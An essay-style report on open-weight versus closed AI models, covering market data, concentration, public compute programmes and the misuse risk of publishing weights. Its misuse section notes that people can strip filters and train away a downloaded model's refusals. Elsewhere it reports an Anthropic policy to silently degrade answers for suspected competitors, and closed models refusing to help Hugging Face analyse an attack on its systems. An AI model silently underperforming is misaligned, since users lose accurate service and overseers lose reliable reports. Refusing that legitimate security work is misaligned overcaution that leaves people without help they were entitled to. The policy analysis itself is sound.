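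Nagle and Yue then looked for customers who were paying for a closed model when a cheaper open one had better scores. Moving all of them to the better model would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Extrapolated to the whole market, the saving was about $24.8 billion for 2025, with other methods giving figures from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. They estimated that existing users of open models would lose only $350 million to $1.23 billion by moving to closed ones. In 2025, then, closed laboratories were still receiving most of the money that open models could have taken from them.

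The $24.8 billion is better read as an upper estimate of what customers were wasting. It leaves out the cost of switching, and some customers may have had good reasons to pay more, such as reliability, legal risk or fit with their existing tools, which benchmark scores barely measure. Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter, though the data show a weakness in the decentralizers' case as much as a strength.

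Usage changed quickly after that. In *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found from OpenRouter's own records that open models had reached about a third of tokens by late 2025. They thought the open share had settled at roughly 30%. Demirer and colleagues, using figures from OpenRouter's public pages, found a slightly lower share that was slipping after August. Neither description held six months later. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the technology investor Tunguz (2026) used OpenRouter's weekly counts to put the open share at 69.1% in the latest week. His figure covers only models that the data identify by name.

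| Period | Source | Measure of OpenRouter tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | Nagle and Yue | Share of closed models | About 80% |
| Late 2025 | Aubakirova and colleagues | Share of open models | About one third |
| Latest week as of 2 June 2026 | Tunguz | Share of open models, among named models | 69.1% |
| Week of 20 July 2026 | Taboga | Share of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | 23% |

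These measures differ, but the change is too large for different definitions to explain. Taboga estimates that weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Open models took most of that growth, but traffic to closed models from the four big US laboratories grew nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion, even as their share fell.

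Token share is also a poor guide to revenue share. If closed models have 30.9% of tokens, as in Tunguz's figures, and still cost six times as much per token, they bring in 185.4 units of revenue (30.9 × 6) for every 69.1 that open models bring in, or about 73% of the total. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published the revenue split for 2026, and the result depends heavily on the price ratio. At eight to one, which is about what Eastwood's averages imply, closed models would take 78% of revenue. At two to one, closer to the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, they would take 47%. If more open developers charge what Moonshot charges, open models will take a larger share of revenue but save their customers less.

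OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimated that it carried just under 1% of all paid use of language models. Nagle thinks it attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models, since its purpose is to make swapping easy. Its data exclude chat subscriptions and the contracts that large firms sign directly with a laboratory or a cloud company. They also exclude open models that people run on their own machines, and in that respect they understate the use of open models. Among US enterprises, the World Economic Forum puts the share of three providers at 88%, which is very different from the OpenRouter results. The OpenRouter figures are better evidence of what developers do when switching is easy than of how the whole market divides.

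### Are open models themselves in few hands?

If customers left three American companies only to depend on one or two Chinese ones, the market would not be much less concentrated. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's market share. Squaring gives the largest firms most of the weight. Four firms with 25% each have an index of 25² × 4 = 2,500, but if one firm has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the index is 4,900 + 300 = 5,200. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero.

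*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) applied this index to downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, using the site's full weekly records of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Its main measures include only downloads of models less than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, which gave them better data than outsiders could collect.

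They found that concentration fell steeply. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. The concentration index, which runs from 0 to 1, started 2021 at roughly 0.3 to 0.6, depending on whether it compares developers or countries. It then dropped as hobbyists and online communities began adapting image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The share of downloads from developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. New intermediaries also emerged, compressing or repackaging other developers' models so that they run on ordinary machines.

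But Longpre and colleagues saw signs that the market might be consolidating again, this time around DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those from Chinese organizations had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. Developers were also disclosing less, with the share of downloads going to models with available training data falling from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Although users had more models to choose from, this made it harder for them to check how the models were made.

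Downloads and paid use can give different impressions, because a small model that thousands of hobbyists try is downloaded more often than a huge one that a single host runs for thousands of firms. Aubakirova and colleagues list the tokens that the ten largest open-weight developers served on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025. DeepSeek had 14.4 trillion of the 33.8 trillion total, or 43%, followed by Qwen with 17% and Meta with 12%. Squaring all ten percentage shares and adding them gives a concentration index of about 2,370, above the 1,800 at which the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated. Two DeepSeek models had more than half of open-model traffic at the start of the period, but by the end no single model had more than about a quarter.

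The lead among open models has kept changing since then. Tunguz writes that DeepSeek's early lead passed to MiniMax and Kimi, then to models from Xiaomi, Alibaba and Tencent, before DeepSeek gained ground again. Customers of open models seem to have several alternatives at any one time, even if most developers are in one country.

### Two shocks on the stock market

Share prices can show which companies investors expect open weights to hurt. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared share prices around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and the launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Prices fell by almost the same amount overall in both cases, but different companies lost the most.

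| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | no data | −35.1% |

DeepSeek had reported very low training costs for R1 and charged less than a tenth of its closest closed competitor's API price. Taboga thinks investors concluded that the industry would need fewer chips. Kimi K3, by contrast, added another very good model to the market at close to the usual price. The shares that fell most were those of Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese laboratories that also publish weights and have little else to sell. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which publish open models too but own cloud services and huge consumer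 businesses, barely moved.

Taboga argues that open weights redistribute profits along the AI supply chain without eliminating them. Customers buy a service that includes the model, the software that connects it to their tools, the hardware that runs it, and technical support. Publishing the weights makes the model cheap, but the companies that own the other parts can still charge for them. The same thing happened after open-source software spread in the 1990s. Microsoft and Amazon ended up making money by running free programs on their clouds.

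Taboga is cautious about what the share prices can prove. Both periods coincided with earnings seasons, and the second also overlapped with a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges. At the time of the July prices, Moonshot had announced the weights but not yet published them. Investors were also wrong about chips in 2025, at least over the following year. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

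### The critique from the left

Before either shock, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West had reached a similar conclusion about where the power lies. They posted their paper in August 2023 and published a revised version in *Nature* in 2024. They argued that "open" AI lets users inspect parts of the system, reuse it and build on it. They did not dismiss these benefits, but they objected to the further claim that openness spreads power. To test it, they went through what it takes to make and sell an AI system.

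Publishing weights does not change a developer's need for chips, large datasets, software frameworks, a way to reach users, and many people to label data and rate answers. Nvidia still dominates the supply of chips, and CUDA, the programming system it sells with them, still makes it hard for developers to use other companies' chips. The two best-known frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, came from Meta and Google. A start-up that builds on a free model will probably rent its machines from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and the more successful it is, the more it will pay them.

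Widder, Whittaker and West also argued that large companies can use openness to strengthen themselves. When outsiders improve a company's free model or framework, the company can put the improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. It can also tell legislators that rules would harm an open community. Zuckerberg acknowledged in his 2024 letter that openness served Meta's business.

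In *Open Source*, an interview published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, Whittaker (2026) called the enthusiasm for open-source AI "narrative arbitrage". She means that people borrow the good reputation of open-source software for something that works differently. A programmer with a laptop can read, change and rebuild an ordinary program, but rebuilding a large model takes enormous amounts of data and computing power. She thinks governments outside the United States and China are especially prone to this mistake, because openness seems to offer them independence that they would otherwise have to build.

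Whittaker thinks open models can be useful, for example when a factory can run one without sending its data to a cloud company, or when a researcher can examine a training dataset. Signal, which she leads, uses a small open model that runs entirely on the phone and finds faces in photographs so that users can blur them. But she argues that large language models are too big to run this way, and that praise for them distracts governments from the concentration of infrastructure. Supporters of public compute hope it will partly address that concentration.

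Evidence since 2023 supports the critique on chips and partly contradicts it on models. Moonshot's shortage of machines and Nvidia's revenue fit the argument that power stays with whoever owns the infrastructure. But the number of companies making models available on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, and most of the newcomers specialized in open models. Widder, Whittaker and West were writing when open models were much further behind, and a reader of their 2023 paper would probably not have expected open models to carry two thirds of the traffic on any large marketplace.

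### When openness serves the incumbent

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-period mathematical model to formalize the suggestion that a large company might open its technology to keep customers. In the first period, an established developer chooses its fee and how much technical material to publish, and a separate firm builds an application on the developer's AI model. In the second, a rival developer arrives and the application firm decides whether to switch. "Openness" here ranges from good documentation to downloadable weights.

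Two kinds of knowledge affect whether an application firm stays with a developer's model or switches to a rival's. The information the developer publishes makes its own model easier to adapt, but some of it also helps the firm adapt the rival's. The firm also learns from using the first model, which makes staying with it cheaper. How much the developer should publish depends on how strong this learning is.

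- If learning is weak, the customer will leave anyway. The developer publishes everything, which encourages use now, and charges a high fee while it can.
- If learning is stronger, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile. The developer keeps its fee high and publishes less, so that the rival's model is harder to adopt.
- If learning is very strong, the developer cuts its fee so that the customer uses the model heavily and gets to know it well. It can then publish more again, because the customer's experience holds it in place.

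The main result for policy is that a law requiring full openness can do more harm than good. Under the last strategy, the developer charges the application firm little at first because it expects to keep the firm as a customer and earn more later. Full openness can make the rival so attractive that the firm will leave anyway. The developer then has no reason to keep its early fee low, so it raises the fee, and the application firm invests less in adapting the model. Xu and colleagues call it an "openness trap" when this early loss is larger than the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear if the application firm can take most of its experience to another model.

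This result is purely theoretical, so it shows that forced openness can backfire, but not how often it would. Researchers could measure how much of what a firm learns about one model still helps after it switches to another. The leading open model on OpenRouter changes often, which suggests that much of this knowledge carries over for developers there. Less of it may carry over for the firms in Demirer and colleagues' data that stay with one model.

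### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia is the clearest example of a large company with an interest in other people's models being free. Its customers buy both models and the chips that run them, so they have more left for chips when models cost less. More companies also need chips if more of them can run a model. Taboga describes the general rule that a firm controlling a bottleneck gains when everything used alongside it becomes cheap. Nvidia also has reason to want many customers, since some of its biggest ones are designing their own chips.

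It is less certain how much falling model prices increase demand for chips. Taboga sees an instance of the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper or more efficient to use raises its total consumption. Demirer and colleagues estimated that cutting the price of one model at one host by 1% raised its usage by only slightly more than 1%, and some of that increase came from customers switching hosts. They concluded that the paradox was unlikely to operate in the short run. New kinds of work, such as agents that run for hours, may account for more of Nvidia's growth than falling prices do.

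On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, which already supported open models, agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where people find them. The price was $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. Fortune (2026) put Hugging Face's revenue at about $150 million a year, about 1/86 of the price, and concluded that Nvidia was buying a strategic position more than a business. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) described the purchase as part of an effort to increase Nvidia's control over the software and tools that developers use. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, presented it as a bet that open models will keep up demand for Nvidia's chips while large customers build their own.

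Huang promised that developers would not need Nvidia's chips to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it, and that the site would keep supporting every model builder, cloud and type of chip. DW quoted Hugging Face co-founder Clem Delangue as saying that he and his colleagues meant to run an "independently neutral platform" inside Nvidia. The promises cover the obvious abuses but protect less against small advantages, such as which models the site recommends or whose chips its software supports first. Future management could also drop the promises.

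The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 28 October 2026). *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍), a Chinese-language account of the same Reuters story, adds that officials were examining whether Nvidia had offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment. The wider investigation began under President Biden, and such an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

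Whittaker's argument fits this case well. Nvidia helped lead the defence of open weights in July, and by September it was trying to buy Hugging Face, their main distributor. If the purchase goes through, the company that sells most of the chips will also own the site from which most people download open models. Other sites could still host the models, since the files would remain free to copy, but Hugging Face is valuable because so many people already use it.

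### What the option to leave is worth

Defenders of open weights can accept nearly all of this and still reply that customers who are able to leave have a stronger bargaining position, even if they stay. For example, a firm that pays a closed laboratory $100,000 a month might be able to get the same work from an open model for $16,000, at Nagle and Yue's discount of 84%. If moving cost $400,000 in staff time and testing, the firm would recover that in under five months. The laboratory's sales staff can do this calculation too, and will hesitate to raise the price. Without the open model, the firm could only threaten to move to another closed laboratory with similar prices.

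The option of switching to open models has so far done little to push prices down. In 2025 closed laboratories charged around six times the price of open models and kept most of their customers. They have responded in other ways. OpenAI published gpt-oss, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 appeared, overtaking K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. Customers may have gained more from faster improvement than from lower bills, although Anthropic might have released the model that month anyway.

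The option may be more valuable as insurance. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, a customer with a working open model could have carried on, perhaps less well. Hugging Face turned to an open model in July, when closed models refused to help it analyse the attack on its systems. In both cases it was enough to have a usable model that no supplier could withdraw. Relying on Nvidia for chips didn't matter, because Nvidia cannot easily switch off a machine it has already sold. A firm that rents machines from a cloud company has less protection, since the cloud company can close its account.

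This kind of protection limits what a supplier can do to its customers, but it does much less to limit the political influence that comes with a company's size. It also weakens with time unless somebody keeps publishing good models. A downloaded model keeps working for as long as its owner has machines to run it, but it falls further behind with every new closed release. Meta has held weights back before, and the Chinese government could restrict Chinese releases. If good open models stopped appearing, within a year or so the closed laboratories would have much less reason to worry about losing customers.

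## What could public compute and publicly owned models add?

A customer can leave a closed AI lab only if a good model has been published and machines are available to run it. Open weights provide only the model. Supporters of public compute want governments to provide machines, so that people can do serious work with AI without private companies' permission.

Much of the case for public AI comes from anti-monopoly lawyers and academics. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that a few firms dominate chips, cloud computing and models, and their proposed remedies include publicly run alternatives. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have called since 2023 for a public option in AI, a model that a democratic government would build and offer alongside commercial ones. In 2023 Schneier also welcomed small open models because they spread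 control over the technology. Daniel Romo, who directs a consortium planning a public computing cluster for California, said in StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026), "We need to reintroduce some democracy into this technology."

### American programmes

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research. It gives American researchers, teachers and students access to computers, data and models that agencies, universities and companies provide. By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one team that is training a model on more than 134 million captioned images to recognize farm pests.

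NAIRR is becoming permanent, but on a small budget. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reported that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run an operations centre. That money pays for a portal, training and coordination. The National Science Foundation has also announced a $100 million programme for state and regional computing hubs. FedScoop noted that when the agency invited bids for the operations centre in 2025, Congress had not authorized a full-scale NAIRR, despite bipartisan support.

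Reliance on corporate donations weakens NAIRR as a check on corporate power. Its private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). A researcher who wants to study these companies critically may depend on computing that they donate and could later reduce.

California's plan, CalCompute, would avoid this dependence. The state's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, describes "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", preferably within the University of California. But according to the text that CounselStack reproduces, the section takes effect only when the legislature appropriates money for it, and the state left CalCompute out of its budget in May 2026. An independent group then formed the planning consortium with the responsible agency's approval. Manifund's *CalCompute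 Framework Report Research Funding* is an appeal for donations to write the report that the law calls for, which is due on 1 January 2027. Meanwhile, California negotiated half-price access to Anthropic's Claude for its agencies in June.

On 16 November the agency proposed a narrower job for CalCompute. Independent researchers would use it to test advanced AI systems and look for security risks. A surcharge on the fees developers pay to outside verifiers would fund it. This makes sense for a small cluster, since testing a model usually takes far less computing than training one. Researchers would still need developers' cooperation to test closed models thoroughly. Romo supports the proposal but thinks communities need some control over the technology, and considers oversight a small part of that.

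### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union already funds 19 "AI factories", which are attached to its public supercomputers and give small firms free support. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories". Start-ups, established companies, academics and public authorities could use them to train, adapt and run models. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the minimum size at 75,000 advanced chips for each of four sites and 100,000 for each of the other three, or 600,000 in all.

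Industry-led consortia will build and run the gigafactories, while the EU and member states buy computing time in advance (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). EuroHPC is the body through which the EU and its members buy supercomputers together. The advance purchases make it easier for a consortium to raise private money because they guarantee it a customer. But the gigafactories will not be public property in the ordinary sense, since the public gets only the hours it pays for and the consortium can sell the rest.

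The headline investment in the EU's AI gigafactories is €30 billion, of which €20 billion should come from private investors. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity* gives the limits on public grants. In the first phase, the EU can give each of the four smaller sites up to €100 million and each of the three larger ones up to €200 million, or €1 billion in total. In the second phase, the limits are €400 million and €800 million, or another €4 billion. Member states are to match both amounts, bringing the public total to €10 billion. Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm, because the rest depends on a long-term budget that governments have yet to agree.

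Procurement has also been slow. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. The deadline moved to 3 December for the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the smaller ones because some governments needed more time to approve their contributions, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Consortia have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to start operating. If a consortium signs in mid-2027, its site could open as late as the end of 2028, two and a half years after the call.

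Much of the money will go to companies that already dominate the industry. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the sites. In a presentation for the Commission, *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, Ceccarelli (2026) put Europe's dependence on foreign AI technology at about 100%. Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute argue that boosting supply and demand in Europe cannot by itself free the market from the dominant US companies.

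Their objection is stronger for chips than for data centres. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) lists Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton as one group of bidders, none of which is an American cloud company. If they win, Nvidia may still sell the chips, but a researcher whose account Amazon or Microsoft had closed could use the gigafactory instead. Public buyers can also reserve computing time for work that no cloud company would find profitable. For example, Agence Europe reported that France has promised to order €100 million of capacity for public administration, including research and hospitals, from a site on its territory.

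### What these programmes could train

| Programme | Public money | Chips | Eligible users | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | $35 million over five years for its operations centre | Supplied by agencies, universities and companies | US researchers, teachers and students | Moving from pilot to permanent programme |
| CalCompute | None appropriated | None yet | Undecided | Planning report due 1 January 2027 |
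| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion, of which €1 billion of EU money is firm | At least 75,000 or 100,000 per site when complete | Companies, academics and public bodies in participating states | Bidding closed for large sites, open for smaller ones |

Private companies plan to spend far more. SpaceX plans to spend more than $74 billion on two AI campuses (Sean, 2026, *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes*), about twice the hoped-for total for all seven gigafactories. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. These commitments fall due over several years, but they are still roughly 25 times the European total, which includes private money.

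We can roughly estimate what the public programmes could do with their chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). An Nvidia H100 chip sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training.

- One company, Voltage Park, promised NAIRR one million H100 hours. That is 3.6 billion seconds of work, or about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fourteenth of what GPT-4 took. It is also shared among many projects.
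- A large gigafactory with 100,000 chips of the same speed could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or 15 times GPT-4's total. Newer chips would do several times better.

NAIRR can therefore support specialized models, fine-tuning and experiments, but not a general model near the frontier. A single gigafactory could train a strong general model if no one else used the site for three months, but it would probably soon fall behind the frontier. In 2024 Belfield projected that a frontier training run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, more than 600 times what the gigafactory could do in 90 days with H100s. Such a run would need about 5 gigawatts of power, and the Arizona campus in SpaceX's plan is to have 6 gigawatts.

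### Publicly owned models

The best-known attempt to build a public model is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of GPT-4's total. The team released the weights, the training code and a full account of the data, so Apertus meets the stricter standard of open-source AI that Kimi K3 does not. A small country's public institutions can therefore build a model that outsiders can inspect from start to finish, though Meta's Muse Spark Open has almost 12 times as many parameters.

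Public bodies can also offer an AI service without training a model from scratch. *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (inewsource, 2026) reports that California's community colleges have asked the state for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network. In their proposal, the colleges promise "a fraction of the cost of commercial solutions". The University of California's previous contract with OpenAI set a minimum of $10 per user per month, and at that rate $21 million would buy a year of ChatGPT for 175,000 people. The community colleges have around two million students, so the network could save money if it reached most of them, though running costs would grow with use. The budget could hardly pay for training a competitive general model, so the colleges would probably have to rely on open-weight models. The University of California is considering something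 similar, but has just announced another deal with OpenAI.

Public compute and open weights complement each other in services like these. The public body supplies machines and staff, and the open model saves it the cost of training. But the service then depends on whoever publishes the next good model, which in 2026 is often a Chinese company.

### A research commons or an allied project

Konwinski proposes a research commons that would bring independent researchers much closer to the frontier. With money from governments, philanthropists and companies, it would let them work on advanced AI without joining a private laboratory. One of his examples of private control is an Anthropic policy that could silently make some answers worse when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the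 decision was its own to make.

Konwinski doesn't want the commons to copy the largest laboratories, because it could not match their budgets. He hopes that having fewer resources would push its researchers towards new architectures, safety techniques and tests that private laboratories overlook. This is plausible for ideas that researchers can try on smaller models, but less convincing for problems that appear only in the largest models, which they could study only if a company gave them access. If the commons did reach the frontier, it would also add another developer there, and some safety researchers think each additional developer makes loss of control more likely. Konwinski answers that "safety is error correction", and that more researchers would find more mistakes.

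Belfield proposes a different kind of public project, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would jointly train frontier models at highly secure facilities. They would start with a pilot, invest more if it worked, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. Access to scarce advanced chips would give countries and companies a reason to join. Belfield thinks such a partnership would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project under one company or one state. But his case assumes that better models will keep requiring much more compute, and he concedes that it would be far weaker if more efficient training methods made that untrue.

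Both proposals would reduce private companies' control of the frontier, but Konwinski's would add a developer, while Belfield's would eventually merge the developers into a single project controlled jointly by several governments and companies. A decentralizer who mainly fears corporate power might accept either proposal. One who also fears governments would have reason to distrust Belfield's, since nobody outside the project could offer a comparable model.

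### Public ownership and open release are separate choices

Public compute and open weights are separate choices, though people often discuss them together. A government that pays for a model doesn't have to publish it, and private companies can release open models without public money.

| | Weights published | Weights kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Private developer | Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open | Claude Fable 5 |
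| Public developer | Apertus | A secure frontier project of the kind Belfield proposes |

A public laboratory that trained a model with dangerous biological abilities could keep the weights on its own servers and give access only to vetted researchers. It could still publish its safety findings and release weaker models for general use. Public ownership therefore need not lead to proliferation. But this arrangement would sacrifice some of what advocates of decentralization value. A hospital, for example, could not keep its own copy of the model, and would depend on the public body's continued permission as it now depends on a company's.

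Keeping the weights private is harder when the public body only rents out machines. A start-up that trains a model at a gigafactory may want to publish it, and a university team may feel obliged to. The public body could make safety tests a condition of using its computing time and require extra approval before anyone releases a model with dangerous abilities. Public money could speed up the spread of dangerous models without such conditions, but very strict conditions might push researchers back to commercial clouds.

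A public laboratory would also have to protect its weights from theft. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Academic computing centres may find that level even harder to reach, because they exist to serve many outside users. A public project that trained frontier models would probably need separate facilities, where far fewer people had access to the weights than at an ordinary university cluster.

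## How much does releasing weights add to the danger of deliberate misuse?

Once the weights of a dangerous model are public, its developer can no longer control who uses it. People who failed to get help from a closed model, or who never tried because its owner monitored use, can download the open one. How much harm this adds depends on what they could already do without it and how well their targets can defend themselves. Researchers have measured the added harm fairly well for cyberattacks and much less well for biological weapons. By November 2026, anyone with enough hardware could download a model that attacked simulated networks about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners that June.

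### What a developer can no longer do

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart. More people can get them, users can customize them more freely and run them on their own machines, and the developer can neither withdraw them nor easily monitor their use. The same property often brings both a benefit and a risk. For example, running a model on its own machines lets a hospital keep its records private, but criminals can also run models locally to hide what they are doing.

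How much monitoring remains possible depends on where people run the model. A specialized hosting company knows which models its customers use, so the developer could arrange for it to watch for abuse. A general cloud company usually doesn't know what its rented machines are running, and nobody watches a machine the user owns. Few people own enough hardware for a model as large as Kimi K3, which makes specialized hosts more useful as a check, though a careful attacker would avoid them.

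People who download a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that users can also train a model to do dangerous things it could not do when the developer tested it. Tests before release therefore can't set a firm upper limit on what people will later do with the weights, although researchers are working on safeguards that would be harder to remove.

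Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless warn against comparing open models with an ideal closed one. Customers who fine-tune a closed model can weaken its refusals in much the same way. Monitoring can also miss misuse, because a request to find flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. But a company selling access can respond to a failure. Publishing the weights, as Seger and colleagues put it, has no "undo" function, and malicious users have the least reason to install a corrected version.

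A developer who publishes weights is therefore making a decision that will matter for years, using only the evidence available at the time. A model that is dangerous to computer networks in 2026 may be much less so in 2029, because defenders keep repairing software flaws and the weights don't improve by themselves. But knowledge of how to make a pathogen goes out of date far more slowly.

### Measuring a release against what already exists

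A release isn't dangerous just because it can't be undone. Published textbooks can't be recalled either, and most do no harm. Kapoor and colleagues therefore judge a release by its marginal risk, which they assess in six steps. One of their examples is automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to find security flaws in other software.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the likely attackers, their resources and their method. Here they are individual hackers, small groups or state-backed teams who use a model to look for flaws.
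2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers had automated tools long before language models. They also have a natural advantage, since they need only one usable flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies run the same tools on their own code, pay outsiders who report flaws, and build systems in layers so that one failure doesn't expose everything.
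4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated this work with an open model.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Models can improve defenders' tools as well, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, that they will spend money on using them, and that stronger models will not change the balance dramatically.

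Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in this case, but they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent. Open image models let people with no skill make such images of anyone they chose, could run on a phone, and had already caused documented harm. Neither new laws nor better safeguards on future models would do much about the copies of these models already in circulation. The framework can therefore support a case against openness as well as for it. However, it has no step for weighing added risk against the benefits of a release, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

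Two of the answers about software flaws are less convincing than they were in 2024. Governments have now tested open models that can carry out parts of an attack on their own, so the assumption that stronger models won't upset the balance needs defending. There is also more evidence of criminal use. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' security analyses, malicious actors and state-linked groups are using AI tools in cyber operations. Those companies can monitor their users, but the developer of an open model usually has no records of how people use it, so a lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety for open models than for closed ones.

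### The early case for caution

Two months after Llama 2 was released, Seger and colleagues argued that some models likely to appear in the near future would be too risky to publish, at least initially, because they might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They did not want to restrict the models available then, which they thought were probably not yet capable enough for the most extreme harms.

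Advocates of openness often cite ordinary software, where publishing the code lets many people find and fix mistakes. Seger and colleagues accepted that publishing code usually favours defenders but gave four reasons AI models could be different. Attackers can disable a published model's safeguards and train it to do new harmful things. They can also study the weights to discover weaknesses they would otherwise miss. Researchers need a lot of time and money to understand a flaw in a model, and often can't fix it as simply as a programmer changes a line of code. Even if they fix it, the fix may never reach the many products others have built on the model.

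Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They judged that Seger and colleagues, in discussing cyberattacks, had neither described the existing risk nor given evidence that open models increased it. They added that an incomplete study may still be right. The criticism fairly described the evidence in 2023, but it could not settle the disagreement, because Seger and colleagues were forecasting the added risk from future models, which nobody could yet measure. The reassuring conclusion about software flaws was also partly a forecast, since it assumed that better models would leave the balance much as it was.

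The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, whose writing group included Kapoor, Bommasani and Seger, offered a different reply, that many small additions can accumulate. Suppose each of ten releases makes successful attacks 10% more common than before. No single release looks alarming, but after the tenth there are about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰) times as many successful attacks. Developers can easily miss the total if each compares its model only with the latest one published by someone else, because every release raises the baseline for the next.

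In October 2026, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, its second large release of the year. The company removed hacking-related material from the training data before publishing the weights. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

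| Model | Share of tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
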